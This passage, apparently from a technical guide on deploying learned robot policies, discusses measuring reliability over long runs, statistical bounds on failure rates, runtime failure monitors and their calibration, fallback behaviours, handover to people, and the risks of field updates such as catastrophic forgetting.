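All these benchmarks score whether the robot completes the task, and sometimes how far it gets, but they usually do not count dangerous failures. An arm can succeed even if it sweeps a glass off the table before putting the bottle in the basket, and it fails if it stops because a hand is in the way. In the SafeLIBERO tests, which did count collisions, π0.5 hit the obstacle in most episodes without a safety filter. The obstacles made those tasks harder than ordinary LIBERO, but a score of 96.9% on the ordinary tasks does not show how often the robot would hit obstacles.

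Some failures also matter more than others, but a success rate counts them all the same. Tang and colleagues list the cause of every failed trial on the real robot. The version trained only on LIBERO failed 23 times. In ten of those trials it ran out of moves, in two it stopped in an unsafe pose, and in one it picked up the wrong object.

A tester can record task success and safety in the same trials. For each change of lamp, layout or instruction, the owner of the example robot would note whether the task succeeded and, separately, whether the arm hit anything, dropped its load, took the wrong object or needed the safety controller to stop it. The tester can use a padded dummy in place of the worker. A few dozen trials can expose a common danger, but showing that a danger is rare takes far more trials.

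## Measuring reliability over long runs and many tasks

In most benchmark trials, someone resets the objects before the robot starts. On a working shift, each cycle starts from the state the last one left. A part that landed crooked makes the next grasp harder, the bins run low, and small errors build up until a person has to step in. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a learned policy from Tommoro Robotics, reports that models with high success rates in single trials could deteriorate rapidly when they had to repeat a task.

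Even if a robot's success rate stays constant, it has little chance of finishing a long job without a failure. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that twenty steps all succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At the same rate per part, the robot would almost never get through a shift of 2,000 parts without a failure. For an even chance of a flawless shift, it would need a success rate of about 99.965% per part.

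Tests of a mobile manipulator that stocks supermarket shelves show the same effect. In *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025), the robot handled more than 98% of 724 objects correctly but fully completed only about 87% of its 70 tasks, which averaged about ten objects each. If each object had an independent 98% chance of success, the robot would have completed about 81% of the tasks. It did somewhat better partly because some tasks contained several failures. Eight of the nine unsuccessful tasks were only partly wrong, and the other needed a person's help.

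### What to count during a continuous run

In a continuous run, the robot repeats its work for a set time, and people help only when it cannot go on. The main measures are:

- tasks per hour, which counts only successful tasks
- mean time between interventions, which is the length of the run divided by the number of times somebody had to help
- time to recover, from the moment something goes wrong until the robot is working again
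- harm-related events, such as collisions and dropped loads

Recovery time has to include the time it takes to notice the failure. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, tested a two-armed robot that inserts and solders cables on an electric-motor line at the Korean company Neuromeka. Two of its 324 operations failed, and each took about 47 seconds to repair. But the robot's software had registered both insertions as successful, so its record alone would have shown no failures. A worker found the faults during routine quality checks.

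Harm-related events need a separate count because most interventions are harmless. The test protocol in *Cortex 2.0* (2026) separates collisions from deadlocks, in which the robot moves back and forth without progress, and from scenes the robot has disturbed too badly to continue. With a single total, an update that halved the deadlocks but doubled the collisions could look like an improvement.

The number of interventions also doesn't show how long they last. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines intervention rate as the share of time the robot spends stopping or asking for help, and recommends reporting it alongside the success rate. Publicity about long runs often leaves out both rates. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) cites a successor to π0.5 that made espresso for 13 hours, and notes that duration and outcomes alone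 do not establish uptime or the burden of interventions.

### One hour of work with Habilis-β

Tommoro's engineers tested Habilis-β and two other policies on a two-armed humanoid. The robot had to take an object from each of two crowded bins and drop both into an open box moving past on a conveyor. Each run lasted an hour. The engineers recorded an intervention whenever a cycle exceeded its time limit or an operator had to abort it, for example with an emergency stop.

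The two rival policies were trained on two kinds of data. The first was ordinary demonstrations, which end when the task succeeds. The second combined "play" data, in which people steer a robot around without a set task, with recordings of the task repeated many times without a reset. The last column of the table is derived from the time between interventions.

| Policy and training data | Tasks per hour | Success rate | Time between interventions | Interventions in the hour |
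|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary | 19 | 19.6% | 46.1 s | 78 |
| π0.5, play and repeated cycles | 79 | 67.5% | 94.6 s | 38 |
| GR00T N1.5, ordinary | 33 | 33.0% | 53.7 s | 67 |
| GR00T N1.5, play and repeated cycles | 63 | 57.7% | 78.2 s | 46 |
| Habilis-β | 124 | 82.7% | 137.4 s | 26 |

The new training data quadrupled π0.5's output, which supports the view that ordinary demonstrations prepare a policy poorly for what earlier cycles leave behind. But even the best policy needed help about every two minutes. If a robot works for 137 seconds and then waits a minute for an attendant to reset it, it works only 70% of the time, and one attendant could keep about three such robots running.

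In simulated runs, training Habilis-β to move faster through free space raised its output from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks per hour but cut the time between interventions from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds. The success rate barely changed (76.8% and 78.5%). A faster robot reaches its next failure sooner because it makes more attempts per hour, so a fair report gives interventions per task as well as per hour.

The time between interventions is also misleading, because it can be well above zero even when a robot almost always fails. In simulation, GR00T N1.5 with ordinary training scored 20.4 seconds but succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts. A robot that stood still would have scored about 20 seconds, the average of the three simulated tasks' time limits (15, 15 and 30 seconds).

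The developers tested their own model on one real task, and an operator decided when an attempt had failed. People could also shuffle the bins after five interventions in a row and refill them when they ran low. The protocol is still much more informative than a success rate from reset trials, but its main reliability score counts an emergency stop the same as a slow grasp, so it does not measure safety.

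### What a record without failures can show

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest plausible failure rate, called the 95% upper bound. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%.

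The same rule applies to operating hours. A stop function at performance level d must fail dangerously less than once per million hours, and demonstrating that by experience alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot would need 342 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would need nine months, but a single dangerous failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours. A broken stop function can go unnoticed until someone needs it, so the hours count only if the function is tested regularly.

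Engineers calculate the failure rate of a safety function from its design and from data on its components. Suppose a stop function has two independent channels, either of which can halt the arm, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average. The controller tests both every eight hours and keeps the robot stopped if it finds a fault. The stop function fails only if both channels fail within the same eight-hour interval, which happens at a rate of about (1/100,000)² × 8 per hour, or roughly once in a billion hours. A manufacturer can check the rate for a single channel by running 100 of them for 3,000 hours. Multiplying the rates assumes that the channels fail independently, but a power surge could disable both at once, so engineers have to analyse such common causes separately.

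Calculating reliability from the failure rates of parts does not transfer easily to a neural network that detects people, because the network has no parts with known failure rates. It fails on certain images, so its failure rate depends on the scenes it processes, which change with each new task. Adding a second network gives less protection than adding a second relay, because both networks may have been trained on similar data and may miss the same worker.

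A large set of test images can also provide less evidence than its size suggests. If a detector misses somebody in dark clothing in one image, it may miss them in all 300 images of a ten-second approach, so those images are close to a single trial under the 3/n rule.

### Too few hours on each task

If the example robot spends its 4,000 hours a year equally on 40 tasks, each task gets 100 hours. A year without failures shows only that the robot fails less than about three times per 100 hours on each task. If the policy also gets new weights every month, each combination of task and weights gets about eight hours. Running that long without a failure shows only that the robot fails less than about once every three hours.

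Pooling all 4,000 hours gives an upper bound of three failures per 4,000 hours, but only for the average across the tasks. Suppose a tester runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees no failures. The pooled upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, but ten trials of a single task without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on that task. If one task fails 26% of the time and the other 29 never fail, the average failure rate is still below 1%.

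*Stow* (2025) shows that a robot's overall success rate can differ greatly from its rate on a particular kind of task. It analyses 100,000 attempts by an Amazon warehouse robot to pack items into fabric shelving, of which 85.9% succeeded. The success rate was 90.7% when the robot could insert or stack an item in free space, but only 66.7% when it first had to sweep other items aside. Defects, mostly items falling to the floor, occurred in 3.6% of the free-space attempts and 9.7% of the sweeps. Sweeps made up about a fifth of all attempts. If fuller shelves raised that share to half, the overall defect rate would rise from 4.8% to about 6.6% without any change in the robot.

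Robots may be less reliable at newly added tasks than their average on the old ones. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026), Xiaomi's humanoids raised their success rate at loading nuts from 90.2% to 98% over four months, but started at 90% on two new tasks. They therefore failed five times as often at the new tasks as at the practised one.

### When older evidence still counts

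Evidence from one task, robot or software version can count towards another if the failure in question would happen in the same way and about as often in both. The hours that the example robot spent sorting plastic parts are good evidence of how often its cameras will lose their connection when it loads castings. They are poor evidence about its grip or joint wear, because the castings are ten times heavier.

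Data on random hardware faults can usually be combined across identical robots doing similar work. A hundred robots running for 100 hours each provide about as much evidence as one running for 10,000 hours, except about wear that begins after the first 100 hours. But robots with the same learned policy share its weaknesses, so extra robots add evidence about the policy only to the extent that they meet different situations.

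Operating hours logged before a software update still count as evidence of reliability for the motors and an unchanged safety controller, but they count for the policy's behaviour only if a comparison of the two versions supports using them. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) advises comparing complete operating configurations, since even a setting that only makes the model compute faster can affect how the robot moves.

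A robot's reliability record can quickly lose its value when the task and the robot change, as they did in BMW's humanoid project in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot maker Figure reports that its Figure 02 robot loaded sheet metal for more than 1,250 hours. BMW's next step, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, was to use the newer Figure 03 to arrange parts in logistics. Figure had also redesigned the wrist electronics because the forearm was the most frequent source of hardware failures, so the old failure rate for that part no longer applies either.

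### Figures from factories and warehouses

Nearly all the public results come from companies measuring their own robots. In November 2026, for example, Xiaomi announced that its humanoids had sorted car console covers for a full eight-hour shift. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that the robots met the day's production requirements. According to Maxam's *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (2026), Xiaomi claimed that no human intervened but did not publish the number of parts or the success rate. The table compares this shift with three other deployments.

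| Deployment | Who measured it | Result | Human help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, packing shelves (2025) | The developers, with human observers checking every outcome | 85.9% success in 100,000 attempts; 224 items an hour, against 243 for people | 4.8% of attempts left a defect to put right | The outcome categories cover items, not people |
| Neuromeka, soldering cables (2026) | The developers, using the factory's quality checks | 322 of 324 operations succeeded in 5 hours 10 minutes; 159 seconds per motor, against 141 for people | Loading and unloading every 12 to 15 minutes, and two repairs | A full shift, and repeated runs |
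| Figure at BMW (2025) | Figure | More than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours | The target was zero interventions per shift | The accuracy and number of interventions achieved |
| Xiaomi, sorting covers (2026) | Xiaomi | One eight-hour shift | None, according to Xiaomi | The number of parts and the success rate |

Amazon's figures are the most useful because the sample is large, people checked the outcomes, and drops and damage have their own categories. Neuromeka's robot had the highest success rate, but two failures in 324 operations are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. The robot also used learning only for the variable parts of one well-defined job and conventional programming for the rest. It worked without a fence under a learned safety monitor, which Kim, Nguyen and colleagues describe as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

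Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that BMW's pilot involved two robots. Their target was to load correctly in more than 99% of cycles. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles at the required 84 seconds each, so a robot could just meet that target and still load incorrectly about four times. Figure does not state whether the 1,250 hours passed without a dangerous failure. Even if they did, that would show only that such failures happen less than about once in 400 hours. *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that BMW's logistics head said in August 2026 that the robots were "still slower than humans".

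*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a Siemens study, reports the kind of disappointing results that rarely become public. Engineers recorded about ten hours of demonstrations to teach π0.5 a single job, putting a transparent bag of accessories into a box. They write that the final success rates "did not meet expectations" but do not state them. The published shares of each type of failure imply at least 13 failures in each of two 30-bag trials, so the success rate was probably no higher than 57%. The most common fault was leaving the bag's contents on top of the product, which would prevent the box from closing flat.

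Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week (*Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026). These totals are evidence of large-scale commercial use, but they do not show how often people had to help. The Chinese company AgiBot has proposed measuring fleets by multiplying the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and their output relative to a person's. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, welcomes the idea but warns that powered-on time often hides operator interventions. The formula also does not account for any harm the robots cause.

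Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, reports on a 24-hour trial that AgiBot ran in a Shanghai convenience store. Six humanoids handled 1,730 tasks, and four of them finished the shift. One of the others could not get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store. Neely advises buyers to ask for a log of such exceptions that shows how often the robot stops, what it does next and who notices.

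## Detecting failure during work and falling back safely

Neuromeka's cable-soldering robot recorded both of its faulty insertions as successes. A runtime monitor is meant to catch such failures while the robot is still working, so that it can stop, put down its load or call for help. Most monitors for learned policies repeatedly compute a score during each attempt at a task and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

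### What a monitor can measure

Suppose the example robot is loading a casting into the machine and something goes wrong. Four kinds of signal could reveal it:

- **Unfamiliar input:** the camera images no longer resemble those from successful runs.
- **Inconsistent plans:** the policy plans to pass the machine's door on the left, then a moment later on the right.
- **Lack of progress:** the arm has hovered in front of the machine for twice as long as usual.
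- **Signals inside the model:** the numbers the policy computes between image and movement resemble those from earlier failures.

Unfamiliar input is a poor sign of failure in a robot that changes tasks often, because a new task looks unfamiliar even when it is going well. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested three monitors that flag unfamiliar input on a simulated robot closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The monitors raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones.

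The other signals require more computation, time or data. Park, Li and colleagues point out in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) that some consistency checks have to generate many possible movements at every step, and that a separate vision-language model is slow to judge progress. A monitor trained on failures needs recordings of failures, which are awkward to label because most of the movements in a failed run are normal ones made before the mistake.

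### Combining a consistency check with a progress check

Agia presents a monitor called Sentinel, which runs two checks in parallel. The consistency check works as follows:

1. The policy typically plans 16 movements, carries out eight and plans again, so the old and new plans overlap for eight movements.
2. At each planning step, the monitor draws a batch of possible plans. A single plan would not be enough, because a policy with two good options may switch between them by chance.
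3. The monitor measures the statistical distance between the old and new batches over the overlap and adds it to a running total.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs, the monitor raises an alarm.

For the progress check, a general vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It outputs whether the robot is failing.

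The table shows the share of failed runs each check caught, followed by the share of successful runs in which it raised a false alarm.

| Task | Consistency check | Progress check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Covering an object (simulated) | 12%, 7% | 79%, 16% | 82%, 20% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

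In the covering task, the policy often put the cover in the wrong place, but its plans agreed with one another, so the consistency check missed most of the failures. Combining the model's answers to several prompts improved the joint result to 88% of failures caught and 11% false alarms.

The chair test had ten failed and ten successful runs, and catching all ten failures is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. The alarm came 9.6 seconds into the run on average, but this does not show how much time remained before any harm. Agia also ran the monitors on recordings. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, so its alarms would come later on a working robot. Newer models may be faster and more accurate.

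How well the consistency check works also depends on the policy. *SAFE* (2025) tested it on simulated tasks and measured the AUC, the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.83 to 0.85 with one vision-language-action model, π0-FAST, but only 0.47 to 0.48 with the related π0. The tests sampled only ten plans per step, which may have weakened the check. Even so, an owner who replaces the policy cannot assume that the old monitor still works.

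*VLA-FAIL* (2026) compares plans the policy has already made, so it does not need to sample extra ones. It combines this comparison with a measure of how far the model's internal features are from familiar ones.

### Predicting failure from inside the model

SAFE uses the features in the last layer of a vision-language-action model, just before the model turns them into movements. A small neural network converts these features into a failure score. Developers train the network on complete runs labelled as successes or failures, without having to mark when a run went wrong. The network adds less than a millisecond to each step.

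*SAFE* tested its failure detector on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST, with 13 tasks such as closing a drawer and putting a lid on a pot. The dataset had 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task, and three tasks were left out of training. The AUC was 0.87 on the tasks used in training and 0.64 on the other three. The paper suggests that the failures had little in common inside the model because the real tasks were so diverse.

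In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how early such alarms come. They ran π0.5 on six simulated tasks and set each monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The table shows the share of failures each monitor had caught by each point in the run. Their own monitor, the progress probe, estimates how much of the task remains.

| Monitor | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | End |
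|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up scores for separate moments | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, using a network with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |

Even the best of these detectors missed nearly a quarter of the failures, and most alarms came in the second half of the run. A late alarm can still stop the robot from starting its next task with a dropped part on the floor, but it is no use against a fast collision.

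Buyers should also check how a developer measured such results. In the LIBERO simulator, successful runs end early and failed runs continue until the time limit, so a detector that only measures elapsed time could appear to detect every failure. *SAFE* avoids this by comparing runs of a task at the same length.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold from successful runs, without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. Its basic form has four steps:

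1. Run the finished policy until it has completed n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. For a false-alarm target α, use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 99 runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. The score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions before, between and after the 99 old scores. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the run, but the reasoning is similar.

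A 5% false-alarm target needs at least 19 successful runs. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score among them. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 per task. Agia's chair test had ten, and the lowest false-alarm rate that ten runs can guarantee is one in 11, or about 9%. Some monitors, such as the one in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), leave out the correction for small samples, so the target is only approximate.

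The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration runs. With one set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. With 19 runs, it could be as high as 18%.

Even a 5% false alarm rate is high for a factory. If the example robot sorts 2,000 parts in a shift and each part counts as a run, it would raise about 100 false alarms. A target of one false alarm per shift would require at least 1,999 successful calibration runs.

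Conformal calibration does not guarantee that the monitor catches failures, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet any false-alarm target. It also does not guarantee that an alarm comes in time. The example arm needs 0.6 seconds to stop when carrying a casting, so an alarm 0.5 seconds before a collision is too late.

Agia removed calibration runs in which the robot succeeded in an unacceptable way, for instance by damaging the box, because the monitor would otherwise treat damage as normal. Calibrating on human demonstrations instead of the policy's own runs caused many more false alarms.

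### What happens when the task or the weights change

The guarantee holds only if the new runs resemble the calibration runs. When the robot switches from plastic parts to castings, it may move more slowly, and a monitor that measures delay could flag every normal run. New weights can change the internal features that SAFE uses, so the old scores may no longer mean the same thing. Even without such changes, worn hardware and drifting sensors undermine the guarantee, according to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), so thresholds may need refitting.

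*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses one constant threshold for the whole run, because changed conditions can alter the robot's speed and make thresholds set for each moment unreliable. A constant threshold removes this source of error but does not restore the guarantee on false alarms. *SAFE* calibrated its detector on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the target in three of five sets of tests.

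Recalibrating for each task takes a lot of time and labor. Suppose the example robot has 40 tasks, each run takes 30 seconds and 80% of runs succeed. Collecting 99 successes per task would take about 4,950 attempts, or 41 hours of robot time, after every update to the policy. Collecting 19 per task would take about eight hours. Somebody also has to reset the objects and label the results.

Pooling the tasks requires less testing, but it can hide problems in individual tasks, as it does with failure rates. A 5% average false-alarm rate over 20 tasks could include one task in which every successful run triggers an alarm.

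Another option is to include likely changes in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. On a real arm, they used 62 extra runs for π0 and 63 for π0-FAST. F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST.

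These gains are less impressive than they look because more than half of the test runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.73 for π0 and 0.77 for π0-FAST. Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may not help with changes they did not include.

### Monitors for tasks they have never encountered

The progress probe is a linear formula that uses π0.5's internal features to estimate what share of a task remains. It needs no recordings of failures. If a task usually takes 20 seconds, about 40% of it should remain after 12 seconds. An estimate of 70% at that point means the robot is behind, and the monitor raises an alarm if the gap is large enough. For a new task, somebody still has to measure or guess the usual duration.

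Bhardwaj and colleagues trained several monitors on three of their six simulated tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits. The table compares the resulting AUC with that of monitors trained on all six.

| Signal and monitor | Trained on all tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images (FAIL-Detect) | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar internal features (FAIL-Detect) | 0.90 | 0.63 |
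| Uncertainty in planned movements (FIPER) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Internal features linked to failure (SAFE) | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Internal estimate of progress (progress probe) | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Monitors that flag anything unfamiliar lose most of their value on new tasks. The other monitors still work well in simulation, but their results on real robots are less encouraging. On unseen tasks with a real Franka arm, the progress probe scored 0.81 and SAFE scored 0.60 when judged moment by moment.

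The progress probe's lead is based on only 20 runs per task. When pouring coffee beans was left out of its training, the probe scored 0.84 on that task. Oddly, when the task was included, it scored 0.26, much worse than guessing. This evidence alone is not enough to choose a monitor for a factory.

### Choosing a fallback

An alarm is useful only if the robot has something safer to do than continue. The table compares the main options for the example robot. "Freeze" means a controlled stop with the motors and gripper still powered.

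| Fallback | When it works well | When it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The arm is moving erratically in open space | The arm is pressing on somebody or holding a blade near a hand |
| Lower the load | The casting is above a clear bench | A hand or foot is underneath, or the grip is already slipping |
| Retreat | The way back is clear | Somebody has stepped behind the arm, or the casting has caught on the machine |
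| Retry | A light plastic part slipped out of the gripper | The object is heavy, sharp or damaged, or the same attempt has already failed |
| Ask a person | The robot can wait safely | Harm is seconds away |

Freezing is usually the best first response to erratic movement because it is quick and doesn't require the robot to understand the scene. A lack of progress is rarely as urgent, so the robot may have time to lower its load and ask for help. Sentinel's two checks could therefore trigger different fallbacks.

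Stopping can be dangerous. If the arm has trapped a hand against the machine, stopping keeps the pressure on, so the arm has to move away or let somebody push it back. Cutting the power may release a casting if the gripper needs power to hold it. A mobile robot that stops in a doorway can block an escape route, and a walking humanoid may fall.

The policy that has just failed should not control the fallback. A conventional program can lower the casting or retrace the arm's recent path at low speed, with the safety controller still able to stop the arm. The right fallback depends on where the robot is in its task. A retreat that works at the sorting bins could drag a casting into the machine's door, so the integrator should choose and test fallbacks along with each new task.

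These monitors miss a quarter of failures, so they cannot serve as safety functions. For now, they are better suited to preventing damage and wasted work.

### Handing over to a person

Recovery from unfamiliar failures still largely depends on people to diagnose the problem or demonstrate a solution (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Who Improves the Robot?*). But people respond poorly to a monitor that is usually wrong. Suppose the example robot fails on 20 of its 2,000 parts in a shift, and its monitor catches 77% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate, like the better version of SAFE in simulation. The monitor would raise about 15 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A supervisor who finds nothing wrong six times out of seven will probably start to dismiss alarms without looking.

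A person who watches the robot continuously may still miss failures. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a dial for rare signals, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Watching a robot that seldom fails is the same kind of task.

People also need time to take over from a robot. Drivers often need several seconds to regain control of an automated car, even though they are already in the driver's seat. A factory worker may have to walk over and find out what the robot was doing and what went wrong. At 1 m/s, the example arm travels 5 m in five seconds. The robot therefore has to reach a safe state before it asks for help, and stay there until somebody comes. If it is holding a casting, it usually has to put the casting down first.

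The request should specify which task failed, what the gripper is holding and what the robot will do if nobody answers. If an operator then steers the arm remotely, the speed and distance limits should stay on, because somebody working from a camera image can easily miss a colleague standing beside the robot.

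## Updating a robot's behaviour in the field

If the example robot keeps dropping the same casting, it can call a person each time, but the fault remains. The maker or owner can try to fix it with a field update, which is a lasting change to the deployed robot's software, model weights, memory or skills. The update may work, but nobody has tested the robot with that change.

### What an update can change

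*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that improve from their own experience after deployment. It describes such a robot in terms of five parts that can change: policy, perception, memory, workflow (how the robot divides a job into steps) and body model (the software's record of the robot's dimensions, sensors and motors). The table gives a more practical breakdown for the example robot.

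| What changes | Example | Undoing it | Inspecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the policy's weights | Retraining on a month of recordings | Easy, if somebody kept the old file | Reading the numbers reveals almost nothing, so it takes tests |
| An adapter, a small module of extra weights | A module for castings | Remove the module | Needs tests, but a tester can switch it on and off |
| Memory | A stored note that the machine's door sticks | Delete the note, if somebody can find it | Easy to read, but its effect on the model is uncertain |
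| Skill library | A new program for opening the door | Remove the program | An engineer can read code line by line |
| Planner | A new order of steps | Restore the old version | Easy for written rules, hard for a learned planner |
| Calibration | A new camera position or payload value | Restoring old values is wrong if the robot itself has changed | Compare the values with a measurement |

Nguyen and colleagues find that developers increasingly put changes into adapters, prompts and code rather than the main weights, because these are easier to test and reverse. But even a small change can be unsafe. For example, a single wrong payload value causes errors in collision detection and in any simulation a developer uses to check later updates.

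*Physical AI* points out that a robot's memory can change while its weights stay the same, which makes memory easy to overlook. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of software agents whose safety training gradually eroded as they accumulated memories they had written themselves. A note such as "workers at bench 3 step back when the arm moves" could have the same effect on a robot, and a release process that tracks only weights would not detect it.

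### How a new task damages an old one

A neural network stores many skills in the same weights. Training it to grip castings adjusts those weights to reduce errors on castings, but does not penalise a worse grip on plastic parts. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained π0.5 on five single-arm tasks, one after another, with 500 demonstrations of each, and then tested it on all five. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give credit for completed steps, so they are not success rates.

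| Task, in the order learned | Trained on this task alone | After learning all five in turn | The same, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| 5 | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

Results were similar on five two-armed tasks, with averages of 88.0, 38.3 and 97.2. A partial score may be less safe than a zero, because a robot that has forgotten the second half of a task can pick up a load and then fail to put it down.

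Replay mixes recordings of old tasks into the new training. Storing 2% of the recordings was enough to prevent any average loss in performance on earlier tasks, while storing 0.2% left a loss of about 9 points. Performance on earlier tasks also fell by 21 points when only 5% of the training batches came from the stored recordings. A maker that keeps its data can use replay easily, but a factory that buys a trained policy may not have the old recordings.

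Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) concludes that large pretrained models retain their skills well, even with very little replay. Zhu and colleagues object that the simulated tasks behind such results resemble one another, and that the pretraining data may have included them. They also point out that earlier studies used data from all the tasks, including ones the model had yet to learn, to calculate the scaling between the model's outputs and physical movements. A factory cannot include future tasks in this calculation, and if it recalculates the scaling after each new task, the same output produces a different movement, which can spoil an old skill even if the weights stay the same.

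*Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) finds severe forgetting in π0 when developers train it on simulated tasks one after another. Replay reduces the loss substantially. Keeping the model's outputs close to its old ones preserves performance on old tasks but hinders learning new ones. On balance, an owner should expect forgetting unless the developer has used replay or a similar method, and should test for it even then. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that replay may protect old skills only under the conditions of the original tests, so retests should include different lighting and a shifted camera.

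Separate adapters reduce the interference but do not remove it. Nguyen and colleagues report 16.0% forgetting for SkillsCrafter, which gives each of 18 skills its own adapter and keeps the adapters mathematically separate, compared with 20.8% for the best rival method.

Updates are more likely to erode a robot's safe habits than its skills, because task scores seldom include those habits. In the HazardArena tests, as models trained only on safe tasks improved, they also completed more of the matching dangerous tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that fine-tuning for one task can change what a model refuses elsewhere, and that merging several adapters can invalidate the assumptions under which developers tested each one. If the demonstrations with castings contain no people, the policy cannot learn from them to slow down near a hand. Replay preserves only what is in the store,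 so the store needs recordings of refusals, stops and careful handovers as well as completed jobs.

### A release process

Suppose the maker has trained an adapter that stops the example robot from dropping castings. A cautious release has six steps:

1. The developer states what the update should change and saves the complete old version.
2. A tester runs both versions on a protected set of old tasks and safety cases. The safety cases might include a dummy hand in the arm's path, a cutter lying where the screwdriver usually lies, and an instruction the robot should refuse.
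3. The tester repeats the safety cases on a real robot with the monitor, filter and fallback it will use at work.
4. The maker installs the update on a few robots, preferably behind fences or at reduced speed.
5. Somebody compares these robots with the rest of the fleet.
6. The maker widens the release or restores the old version.

*Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey by Zhou and colleagues of robots that help to train themselves, separates two decisions in this process. Accepting an update makes it the starting point for later development, while releasing it authorises a robot to use it under stated conditions. A developer might accept the casting adapter after step 2 because its score improved, even though there is no evidence yet that it is fit for work beside people.

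Developers have to keep the protected test set out of training, and even then it becomes less reliable with repeated use. If they try twenty adapters and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, and each further round of selection fits the robot more closely to those particular tests. They need some fresh cases for the final decision.

Testing the policy together with its safeguards matters because new weights can make the monitor less well calibrated, and a filter can hide that the policy has got worse. Zhou and colleagues add that raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interruptions can conceal declining safety.

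A limited release quickly reveals faults in tasks that robots do often. At 2,000 parts per eight-hour shift, one robot makes 340 sorting attempts in under an hour and a half. But if each robot hands over a tool only twice a day, five robots need 34 working days to make 340 handovers. A limited release also provides little evidence about rare injuries. If five robots each work 80 hours without a dangerous event, this shows only that such events happen less than about once in 133 robot-hours. The main safety benefit of a limited release is that a bad update reaches fewer people.

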